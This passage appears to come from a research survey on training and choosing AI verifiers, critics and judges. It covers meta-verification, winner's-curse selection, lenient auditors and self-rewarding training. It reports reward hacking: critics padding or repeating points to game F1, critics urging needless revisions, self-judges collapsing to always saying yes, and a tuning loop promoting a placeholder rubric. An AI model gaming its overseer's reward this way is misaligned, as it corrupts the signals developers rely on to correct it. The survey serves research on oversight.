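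Some outside evidence supports the system as a whole. Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own verification attempts. Training against a verifier that mostly invented its objections would probably not have produced a generator this good, but these results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

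The company used the same design to train the generator to criticise its own proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So Shao and colleagues based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. They again scored the assessment by multiplying the accuracy of its score by a rating of its reasons. A generator whose proof is worthless now receives 0.24 for correctly explaining why it fails, and nothing for calling it perfect.

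*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models reach a correct verdict for bad reasons, using 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics for which experts had written full analyses. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if it also located the errors and explained them much as the experts did. The average drop across all the models tested was 12.3 percentage points. Nothing suggests that these models were hacking a reward, but the drop is a rough estimate of how much undeserved reward they would receive if someone started training them on verdicts alone.

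Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier both ways and tested both versions on 94 new proofs. Before training, the verifier rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Rewarding only verdicts raised this to 67.3%, while rewarding reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. Both versions also accepted fewer valid proofs, about 66% instead of 76%. This comparison avoids DeepSeek's circularity because it counts only whether the verdicts match the experts', but with 94 proofs, the gap between the two methods is only a few cases.

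DeepSeek's verifier became no more accurate when its reasons were rewarded, which is odd if rewarding reasons improves verdicts. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation from work on a verifier that checks whether an image matches its description. It also found that a single reward combining verdicts and reasons did little for the accuracy of verdicts. In such a reward, good reasons count only when the verdict is right, so a weak verifier seldom gets credit for them and learns little from that part. Training verdicts and reasons as separate tasks worked better. However, DeepSeek's verifier was probably not weak in this sense, so the explanation may not apply to it.

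### Rewarding the critic for the next attempt

A developer can reward a critic for the results of its critiques instead of grading the critiques themselves. The generator answers a question, the critic comments, the generator revises its answer, and the critic gets a reward if the revision is correct. This seems harder to cheat, since an invented fault shouldn't help the generator correct its answer.

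In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three rewards of this kind on school mathematics problems, training a 3-billion-parameter critic while keeping the generator fixed. The first reward was 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 otherwise. The second was the change in correctness from the original answer to the revision. The third was 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revised answer was wrong.

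Rewarding the critic for the revision's correctness, or for the change in correctness from the first answer, made it too conservative. It learned to protect right answers but not to get wrong ones fixed, and in effect encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. It makes sense that the two rewards acted alike. The first answer exists before the critique, so subtracting its correctness shifts the reward for every critique of that answer by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

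The 1.0/0.2/0 reward made the critic too aggressive. It got more wrong answers fixed, but it also went on talking the generator out of right ones. To see why, suppose half of the first answers are wrong, and that urging a change fixes 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones. Suppose also that the generator changes nothing unless the critic urges it to. A critic that always urges a change earns an average of

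$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

per answer, and one that never does earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

| Critic's habit | Final answers correct | Average reward (1.0/0.2/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Never urges a change | 50% | 0.10 |
| Always urges a change | 55% | 0.27 |
| Urges a change only when the answer is wrong | 70% | 0.30 |

A critic that doesn't read the answers can still get 90% of the reward earned by one that always tells right answers from wrong ones. Learning to tell them apart would add 15 percentage points to final accuracy but only 0.03 to the reward.

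The same hypothetical rates could also explain the conservative critics. If the reward is the final accuracy, always urging a change is better than never urging one only when more than 43% of the first answers are wrong. The generator alone got about 34% of this dataset's test problems wrong, so never urging a change would have been the better of the two policies. Under the 1.0/0.2/0 reward, the threshold falls to 13%, and always urging a change is clearly better.

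The aggressive critic fits the definition of reward hacking, since in the example its reward nearly triples while the final accuracy rises by only five points. The conservative critic is a less clear case. Its reward was what the developers cared about, and a critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would have received far more. The critic seems to have learned a simple habit that brought a fairly high reward. Xi and colleagues found that with all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

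Xi and colleagues' repair has two stages. For the first 500 steps, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For another 500 steps, it receives a reward for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. On the competition problems in MATH, 82.8% of this critic's verdicts were correct, compared with 69.3% for the best critic trained on revisions alone. The generator's final accuracy was 48.6% with the repaired critic, 46.1% with the revision-only critic, and 36.9% with no critic. Without the verdict reward and drift penalty in the second stage, the critic's verdict accuracy fell to 77.7%.

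The first stage has the same gap as DeepSeek's original formula, because it rewards a critic that correctly judges an answer to be wrong but identifies the wrong step as the error. The second stage narrows this gap, since a misleading reason makes a successful revision less likely. It can't close the gap completely, because the generator may find the mistake just from being told that its answer is wrong. The critic is then rewarded even though its reason didn't help.

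Rewarding a critic for successful revisions can work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic of computer programs when the revised program passed its tests. On a set of hard contest problems, one round of criticism raised the generator's success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%. Reinforcement learning also reduced how often the critic's advice broke a correct program, from 3.03% of all problems to 0.85%. But the critic's ability to tell passing programs from failing ones barely improved, from 68.6 to 69.1 out of 100. That fits Xi and colleagues' complaint that such rewards improve the advice more than the judgement. The weak judgement did little harm here, perhaps because the generator failed more than nine in ten problems, leaving few correct programs to break.

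### Rewards that look at the critique

The other approach is to include the critique itself in the reward, by comparing it with one that a person wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for judges that read two replies, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and pick the better one. A judge that guesses is right half the time. The paper found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 44% of those made by a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge picked the better of two replies about the French Revolution but said both were factually correct, when the worse one contained historical errors. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a critique was counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, and two people can have different good reasons for the same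 choice.

Wang and colleagues first rewarded the judge for recall, the share of points in the human's critique that also appear in the judge's. The judge learned to list an excessive number of points, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. Recall does not penalize irrelevant points, so a long enough list will cover whatever the human mentioned.

They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match the human's:

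$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the human made two points and the judge covers both in a list of twenty, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1, so F1 is only 0.18 and padding no longer works. Late in a long training run, however, the judge began to repeat the same criticisms over and over. The reward for its critiques rose to unreasonable levels while its picks got worse.

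Repetition could have earned the judge its bonus, which required an F1 above 0.5. Suppose the judge makes two points, one of which matches one of the human's two. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and there is no bonus. If the judge writes the matching point nine times, and the model doing the comparison counts every copy, nine of the judge's ten points match. Precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, so the judge gets the bonus without adding a new point. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. This addresses repetition, but not other tricks that might emerge in a longer training run.

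With that fix, the critique reward still improved the judge's picks on all seven benchmarks, by just under two percentage points on average. A judge trained on picks alone used a smaller vocabulary and leaned on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Wang and colleagues also trained one generator against each judge and had four other models compare the generators' outputs. Those models chose the generator trained with the critique-rewarded judge 52% of the time and the other one 39%, with the rest tied.

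McAleese and colleagues built the code critic CriticGPT in 2024 and trained it through RLHF on rankings from contractors. A contractor would insert a subtle bug into a program, describe it in writing, and then rank several critiques of the program. The contractor could see at once whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, but had to check any other claim from scratch.

McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more bugs, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A reward for bugs caught would therefore have favoured padding. But the contractors who ranked the critiques had instructions to prefer accurate, concise ones, and the critic trained on their rankings invented fewer bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less thorough than the ordinary ChatGPT of the time.

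To get some thoroughness back, the researchers had the critic write many partial critiques of each program. They kept the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gave longer critiques that caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would be best for training a generator. That presumably depends on who reads the critique. A generator in an automated loop might act on false claims. A contractor working with the critic could delete them, and such teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while inventing fewer.

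### Rewarding format or agreement

Some overseers are trained on rewards that don't depend on whether their judgments are correct. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to invent questions, answer them, and judge both the questions and the answers in turn. There are no reference answers, so the judge's reward depends only on the format of its output. It earns 1 if the output contains exactly one score in the required tags, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 otherwise.

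A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 in the right layout would earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on format. It neither encourages nor discourages uniform scores. Once every output has the right layout, all outputs earn the same reward, and the judge can learn nothing more from it. Any accuracy the judge has must therefore come from the original model, from its instructions to be strict about errors, or from training in the other two roles.

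Chen and colleagues report that the system averaged 59.9 over 22 benchmarks with judge training and 57.2 without it. Judge training could plausibly help, because a score that the program can't read gives the answering role no useful signal. But the benchmarks measure the model's answers, not its judgements, and some of the difference may be chance variation between runs. Removing the format reward, which is the judge's only reward, should also have left the judge untrained, yet the average in that test was 59.4.

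An evaluator can also earn its reward when a generator's outputs agree with each other. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write long research reports, which have no answer key. An evaluator chooses the criteria for each question, the generator writes several reports under those criteria, and the evaluator's reward is the average agreement between the conclusions of each pair of reports. Zhu and colleagues say this measures stability and does not directly test correctness.

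Suppose the generator writes four reports, and the evaluator's reward is the share of pairs whose conclusions match. If three reports reach the right conclusion and one doesn't, three of the six pairs match and the evaluator earns 0.5. If all four reach the same wrong conclusion, it earns 1. The evaluator could therefore learn to prefer criteria that make the reports predictable, such as ones that reward vague conclusions nobody could disagree with. Zhu and colleagues guard against poor criteria with a fixed controller outside the training loop that limits which criteria the evaluator may choose, though this protection depends on the quality of the controller's rules.

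### Who checks the meta-verifier?

Adding a meta-verifier invites an obvious objection, which one can set out as an argument:

1. A critic rewarded only for its verdicts can earn full reward with false reasons, so something has to check the reasons.
2. Training produces far too many critiques for people to read, so the checker must be a model.
3. That model also trains on a reward, and its reward has the same gap.
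4. So something has to check its reasons too, and the same goes for every checker added after that.

If this is right, each new layer only moves the weakness up a level, and the chain ends with a model that nobody checks.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier lists the problems it finds in the verifier's analysis and then gives a score. Its training rewards scores close to the mathematicians' own, so it could give the right score for invented reasons, as the verifier could.

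It's less clear that nonsensical reasons from the meta-verifier would matter, because nobody uses its comments to revise a proof and only its score enters the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier would still work as long as its scores were accurate. The argument therefore holds only if the scores stop being accurate once a verifier trains against them.

Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human one, and used its predictions as a reward where no human critique existed. When they left this model fixed, its accuracy declined steadily as the judge's critiques changed. It stayed accurate when they updated it at every step, using the judge's new critiques on questions that had human critiques. This suggests that such a model could remain accurate, but only with a continuing supply of human critiques to compare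 against.

The main reply to the regress is that each layer's task is easier than that of the layer below. Finding a fault in a proof requires reading every step, but confirming a verifier's claim that step 4 divides by a quantity that might be zero requires looking only at step 4. Errors should then shrink from one layer to the next, so people need to check only a small sample at the top. Shao and colleagues argue this and add that models learn meta-verification from fewer examples, but they give no figures for either claim.

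Confirming a fault is plausibly easier than finding it when the fault is something like a division by zero. But confirming that a theorem doesn't apply to some unusual case may take as much understanding as noticing the problem in the first place. Some faults are also real but unimportant. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, almost always because it treated a harmless omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. A checker that confirmed only that the omission or notation was there would have approved those rejections.

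The best figure in favour of the reply is from Kong and colleagues, whose meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. But the model was given the experts' own analysis of each proof, so its task was to compare two texts. When it judged the proofs without that analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly how well models judge critiques unaided. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then asked three models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 73% of the critiques, GPT-5 mini on 49%, and GPT-4o mini on 27%. With a human critique to compare against, the best method reached 94%. The sample is tiny, the models are no longer the strongest available, and the critiques concerned chat replies, where a fault is more a matter of opinion than in a proof. The test also doesn't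 show that confirming a fault is as hard as finding one, because it didn't measure both on the same items. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a model working alone can easily confirm a fault.

People benefit from a reference too. McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug. Most of the evidence that checking is easy therefore comes from cases where someone had already found the fault.

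When the training data already marks the faults, a developer may not need a model to check the critic. Zhang and colleagues had their image verifier draw a box around whatever was wrong with a picture, and scored the box by its overlap with one supplied in the training data. Verifiers trained with this rule scored 66.1% and 67.1% on a benchmark for visual verification. When the verifiers instead explained the fault in words and another model compared the explanation with a reference, they scored 66.2% and 67.0%. The overlap rule doesn't need a further model to check it, because it has no weights to exploit and doesn't involve reasons that could be invented. But it requires correct boxes to begin with, and a box can't mark some faults, such as a gap in a proof.

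DeepSeek instead took people out of the labelling. As its generator improved, the verifier needed new examples of correctly scored proofs, but mathematicians were finding the errors harder to spot. So the verifier wrote many independent analyses of each new proof. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier assessed it several times and counted it as valid if most of the assessments confirmed it. If enough valid analyses agreed on the lowest score that any analysis had given, that score became the proof's label. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults, the label was 1. The company discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

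Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier notices only occasionally. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a gap, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But repetition can't catch a gap that the verifier never notices, and neither can the meta-verifier, because it reviews only the faults that an analysis reports. With no faults reported, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof.

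## What happens when overseers are chosen by their scores

Developers who need a judge often try several models, or several prompts for one model, and keep whichever agrees best with human experts, because this is easier than training one. This is still optimization, even though no weights change, because the developer picks the highest-scoring candidate, as best-of-n selection does with answers. Anything that raises a judge's score makes that judge more likely to be chosen, including luck and scoring mistakes.

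### The winner's curse

Suppose twenty judges all agree with experts on 70% of cases. The developer doesn't know this and tests each judge on 50 cases. Chance alone typically moves a score on 50 cases by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best judge appears to reach about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82%. In use it will agree with experts 70% of the time, like the other nineteen. Statisticians call this form of regressional Goodhart the winner's curse.

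The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a test four times as long halves it. The number of candidates matters less. With a hundred judges instead of twenty, the best score on 50 cases would be about 86%. The excess is also smaller when the candidates make the same mistakes, as twenty versions of one judge might, because luck that raises every score equally doesn't affect which one is chosen.

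Real judges differ in accuracy, so picking the top scorer usually brings some actual improvement. The last two columns below are for hypothetical judges whose true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of five points.

| Test cases | Best score, all judges truly 70% | Best score, judges differ | True accuracy of that judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| 200 | 76% | 81% | 78% |
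| 800 | 73% | 80% | 79% |

A larger test makes the winning overseer's score less inflated and also selects a better overseer. Retesting the winner on fresh cases removes the inflation but doesn't improve the selection. The new score is right on average because it excludes the luck that helped the overseer win, but with 50 cases it will still typically be off by about six points.

### Reusing the same test cases

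Developers often reuse the same cases for many rounds of selection. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. A developer who tunes a judge's instructions goes through the same steps, although the models in this study were not judges.

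With 16 items, the final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a set of banking queries, loops with 16 items raised the score on those items by 12.5 points without improving held-out accuracy. The larger set led to better instructions for classifying questions but not for school mathematics.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version, but these didn't reliably help. In a small audit, they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

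A developer with few labelled cases can also use the same cases for both selection and testing, in different rounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split a pool of cases in two, weight the candidates by their scores on one part, measure performance on the other, and average the results. This estimates how well the selection procedure does on new cases, rather than how well the winner did on the cases used to choose it. The pool must still be separate from the cases used to write the candidates.

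*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a larger gap in an actual judge, which rated directories of code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The judge matched the reference exactly 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 with the same instructions.

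Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. The full set includes the original 15, so if the judge matched the same 12 again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Luck could explain a good part of the gap. A judge with a true match rate of 52% will match at least 12 of 15 about one time in forty, so among twenty independent versions there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score that high.

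Some of the drop may come from a difference in raters, because senior engineers had rated the 15 directories, while a model tuned to imitate them had rated the other 39. The result is good evidence that 80% was too optimistic, but weaker evidence about how much of the overestimate came from tuning.

Selection can also reward a mistake in the scoring program. In an early version of Wahi's loop, the second model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the judge with the placeholder rubric. More test cases would probably not have prevented this, because the lower error wasn't due to chance.

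### Benchmark rank and training results

Even if a developer measures each judge's accuracy almost perfectly, the judge that scores best on the test may not be the best one to train against, because training changes the answers it has to evaluate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the same problem in choosing treatments. It constructs a model that predicts outcomes accurately across the available data but recommends a treatment where data are sparse, and the predicted benefit is actually zero. Splitting the data doesn't expose the error, because neither half has enough cases of that kind.

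How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on what the developer does with the model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which the model must pick the one good answer out of four. They also used each model for best-of-n selection, choosing among 16 answers from a fixed generator. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so it was a good guide for this use.

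They then trained a generator against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators, and some of the top scorers produced much worse ones. The largest drops occurred when the reward model and the generator were built on different base models. A developer who chose the highest-scoring reward model could have done worse than one who chose a middling reward model from the generator's own family.

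Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training setup, so a generator that improved and then collapsed would still have looked good. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much a generator can learn from a reward model than of how long the reward model can withstand optimization.

A reward model's accuracy alone does not determine how quickly a generator trained on it improves. Accuracy measures how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order, but ignores how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a generator can improve slowly under a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly under a much less accurate one. The less accurate model can get most pairs wrong, as long as it ranks one excellent answer above the worse ones, because training then pushes the generator toward that answer.

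In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. When they trained the same generator against each judge, the reward rose in both runs, but the generator trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

The two judges differed more in their reasons. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when someone is upset about a bad presentation, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A generator can exploit that by adding bullet points.

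Across seven judges, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained generators. The share of cases in which both the choice and the reasons were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, this contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.8 for accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for the stricter measure. So accuracy ranked those six fairly well but did not show that RRM-32B would fail, which is what a developer most needs to know.

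*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can pick answers suited to a particular user, reports weaker results. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. The comparison appears to involve only six reward models, so these figures are very uncertain.

Lyu and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of exploitation. Together, these results suggest using benchmarks to rule out bad judges, then using short training runs with a hidden check to choose among the rest. The same caution applies to choosing a monitor by its accuracy before training.

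### Choosing a lenient overseer

The developers discussed so far wanted an accurate judge but sometimes picked the wrong one. The pressure is different when whoever picks the overseer benefits from a favourable verdict.

Suppose a company must show that its model is safe, and can choose among five judges. The model is unsafe, and each judge has an independent 20% chance of passing it. The chance that at least one judge passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the company reports only the verdict it likes best, it more than triples the false-acceptance rate. Testing the judges more thoroughly wouldn't help, and might make the lenient ones easier to find.

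Human auditing has the same problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit but chose and paid their own auditors. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

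The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

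Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that linking the two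 mattered.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the change came not only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, but also from firms adapting to what their customers wanted.

An AI judge with fixed weights wouldn't adapt in this way, because it has no future income to protect, although fees and the threat of losing work might influence a company that sells judges. Rewarding the judge for accuracy would mean training it, and it could then learn to game that reward. Even with fixed weights, selection can favour lenient judges, because a developer can try several and keep the one that gives the most favourable verdicts.

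The same conflict of interest arises in AI oversight, since AI companies commonly choose and run the overseers of their own models. Even an outside investigator may depend on the company. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for higher usage limits. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. This doesn't show that the model favoured OpenAI, and Hall and Thompson leave open whether a company's model can fairly audit another from the same company.

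Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a second overseer can examine the same output. In Gujarat, the engineers typically came ten days after the auditor, when pollution might have changed. But the engineers could measure a physical quantity, while a repeat check of an AI judge's verdict on a long research report may only add another opinion.

Factories also cleaned up because they feared penalties. Similarly, a generator responds to verdicts only if someone acts on them. If developers use the verdicts for training, the generator may improve or learn to fool the judge. Factories could likewise fool auditors by running cleaner on audit days, since they knew the dates in advance.

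A regulator could draw a judge at random from a pool that the company doesn't control. This would stop the company from choosing a lenient judge, but it would do little about errors that every judge in the pool shares.

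## Judges that share weights with the model they judge

The cheapest overseer a developer can choose is the model already in training. In self-judging, a language model writes an answer and then scores it in response to a second prompt. Training a model on its own scores is called self-rewarding training. It needs no separate judge or reference answers, so developers can use it even when no stronger judge exists.

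The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a production model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, the model scored 87.0, or 89.6 with the majority of six votes. The best version of GPT-4o in the comparison scored 86.7. But these scores are for a judge with fixed weights, and self-rewarding training changes the judge's weights at every update.

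### Two ways to raise the same reward

Let θ stand for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that it gives answer y to question x, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score it then gives that answer. The average score is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\right]$$

The weights appear in this expression twice, so its gradient (the direction in which J rises fastest) has two parts:

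$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\right]}_{\text{improvement term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\,\right]}_{\text{leniency term}}$$

The improvement term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The leniency term raises the scores of answers the model already writes, good or bad. With a fixed outside judge, the leniency term is zero.

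Suppose again that 40% of answers are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.48. Turning one answer in a hundred from wrong to right adds 0.007, while raising both acceptance rates by one percentage point adds 0.010. A judge that accepted everything would give every answer the maximum reward, so better answers would earn nothing extra.

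*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and calls the problem gradient coupling. The argument applies in full only to algorithms that follow both terms, and the common ones don't. GRPO computes the scores and then treats them as constants, which drops the leniency term. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also drops it, because it uses the scores only to decide which of two answers to make more likely. The experiments below all use one of these methods or a close variant.

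Leniency can still enter, because an update meant to change the answers also changes the judge. If the update moves the weights by a small amount $\eta g$, the score of any given answer changes by about

$$\eta\, g \cdot \nabla r_\theta(x,y)$$

Nothing in the algorithm keeps this effect on the judge's scores at zero. It could also be negative, making the judge stricter, so it is drift rather than a search for leniency. In GRPO, a uniform rise in scores gives no advantage, because each answer is compared only with others scored by the same judge.

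The judge may still drift towards leniency. Dash and colleagues suggest that a model may be most overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to write. Training makes accepted answers easier to write, including wrong ones, so the model could become more confident in its mistakes. The generator can also exploit the judge's existing flaws, as it would with a fixed judge.

### Always-yes collapse

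Dash and colleagues tested self-judging on instructions such as a request for three bullet points about Paris that don't use the word "travel". Another model turned each instruction into a checklist. The model in training, based on Cohere's Command R7B, wrote a response and then answered yes or no to each item. Its reward rose with the number of items it marked as satisfied. As a hidden check, a rule-based program tested exactly whether the response followed the instruction.

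By step 400, the share of responses passing the hidden check had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the measured reward had risen. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge outputs yes for almost every item, whatever the response contains. They trained with GRPO, but they don't make clear whether training in this run also rewarded the yes verdicts themselves. If it did, the reward directly caused some of the leniency.

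Training would stop once every response got the same score, so the damage probably happened earlier, while the remaining score differences rewarded something other than following instructions.

In another run, Dash and colleagues used the untrained model as a fixed judge. After 200 steps the generator scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The model seems to have been too weak a judge to train itself, and sharing weights seems to have made its signal actively harmful. The runs had different lengths, so this comparison is rough.

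The repair collects several verdicts on each item to reduce noise. It also trains the model to judge correctly, using labelled examples and some of the model's own recent responses. The model labels those responses itself, and only items on which its verdicts lean clearly one way are used for training. Finally, the repair adds a penalty for yes verdicts on failed responses.

The reason for the penalty comes from a standard formula. If a judge gives scores R(x,y) and training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal generator is

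$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the developers want scores that make known good answers likely under this ideal generator. The judge's weights should then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good answers}}[\nabla R] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\nabla R]\Big)$$

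This raises the scores of good answers and lowers the scores of whatever the generator writes. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing because the two parts cancel, so indiscriminate leniency no longer helps. Dash and colleagues approximate the subtracted part by penalising yes verdicts only when the response failed the checklist as a whole, because a penalty on every response would punish good ones too.

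With labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8%. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, adding the model's own responses gave 76.3%, and using eight verdicts gave 77.0%. Fixed outside judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters gave 84.2% and 85.0%, but after 500 steps of training, whereas the repaired runs lasted only 100. Those runs therefore don't show that the repair would prevent a collapse at step 400. The repair also needs labelled examples, which self-judging was supposed to avoid.

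### Is the judge fooled, or has it changed?

When a self-judging model's scores rise while its work gets worse, the generator may have learned to exploit flaws in the judge, or training may have altered the judge. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated these possibilities using a model that both draws and interprets pictures. The model rated how well each picture it drew matched the prompt, and that rating was the reward. Their version of GRPO blocks the gradient through the rating, so the update had no leniency term.

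One study compared a judge that shared the generator's changing weights with one that kept the starting weights. It used three other models that rate images as an outside measure. It defines self-verifier capture as a rise in the model's own score together with a fall in the outside score.

Capture happened in all five runs with the frozen judge. In those runs the generator lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark of whether pictures match their prompts, compared with 9.4 points when it shared weights with the judge. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from flaws the judge had from the start. The pictures still looked coherent but strayed from the prompt, as when a white truck became a van.

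To check whether the shared judge had also changed, Chen and Pan had it score a fixed set of good and bad pictures throughout training. Its AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.630, while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.812. Raising every score equally would not have changed the AUROC, so the shared judge had become worse at telling good pictures from bad ones, which is a more serious fault than leniency.

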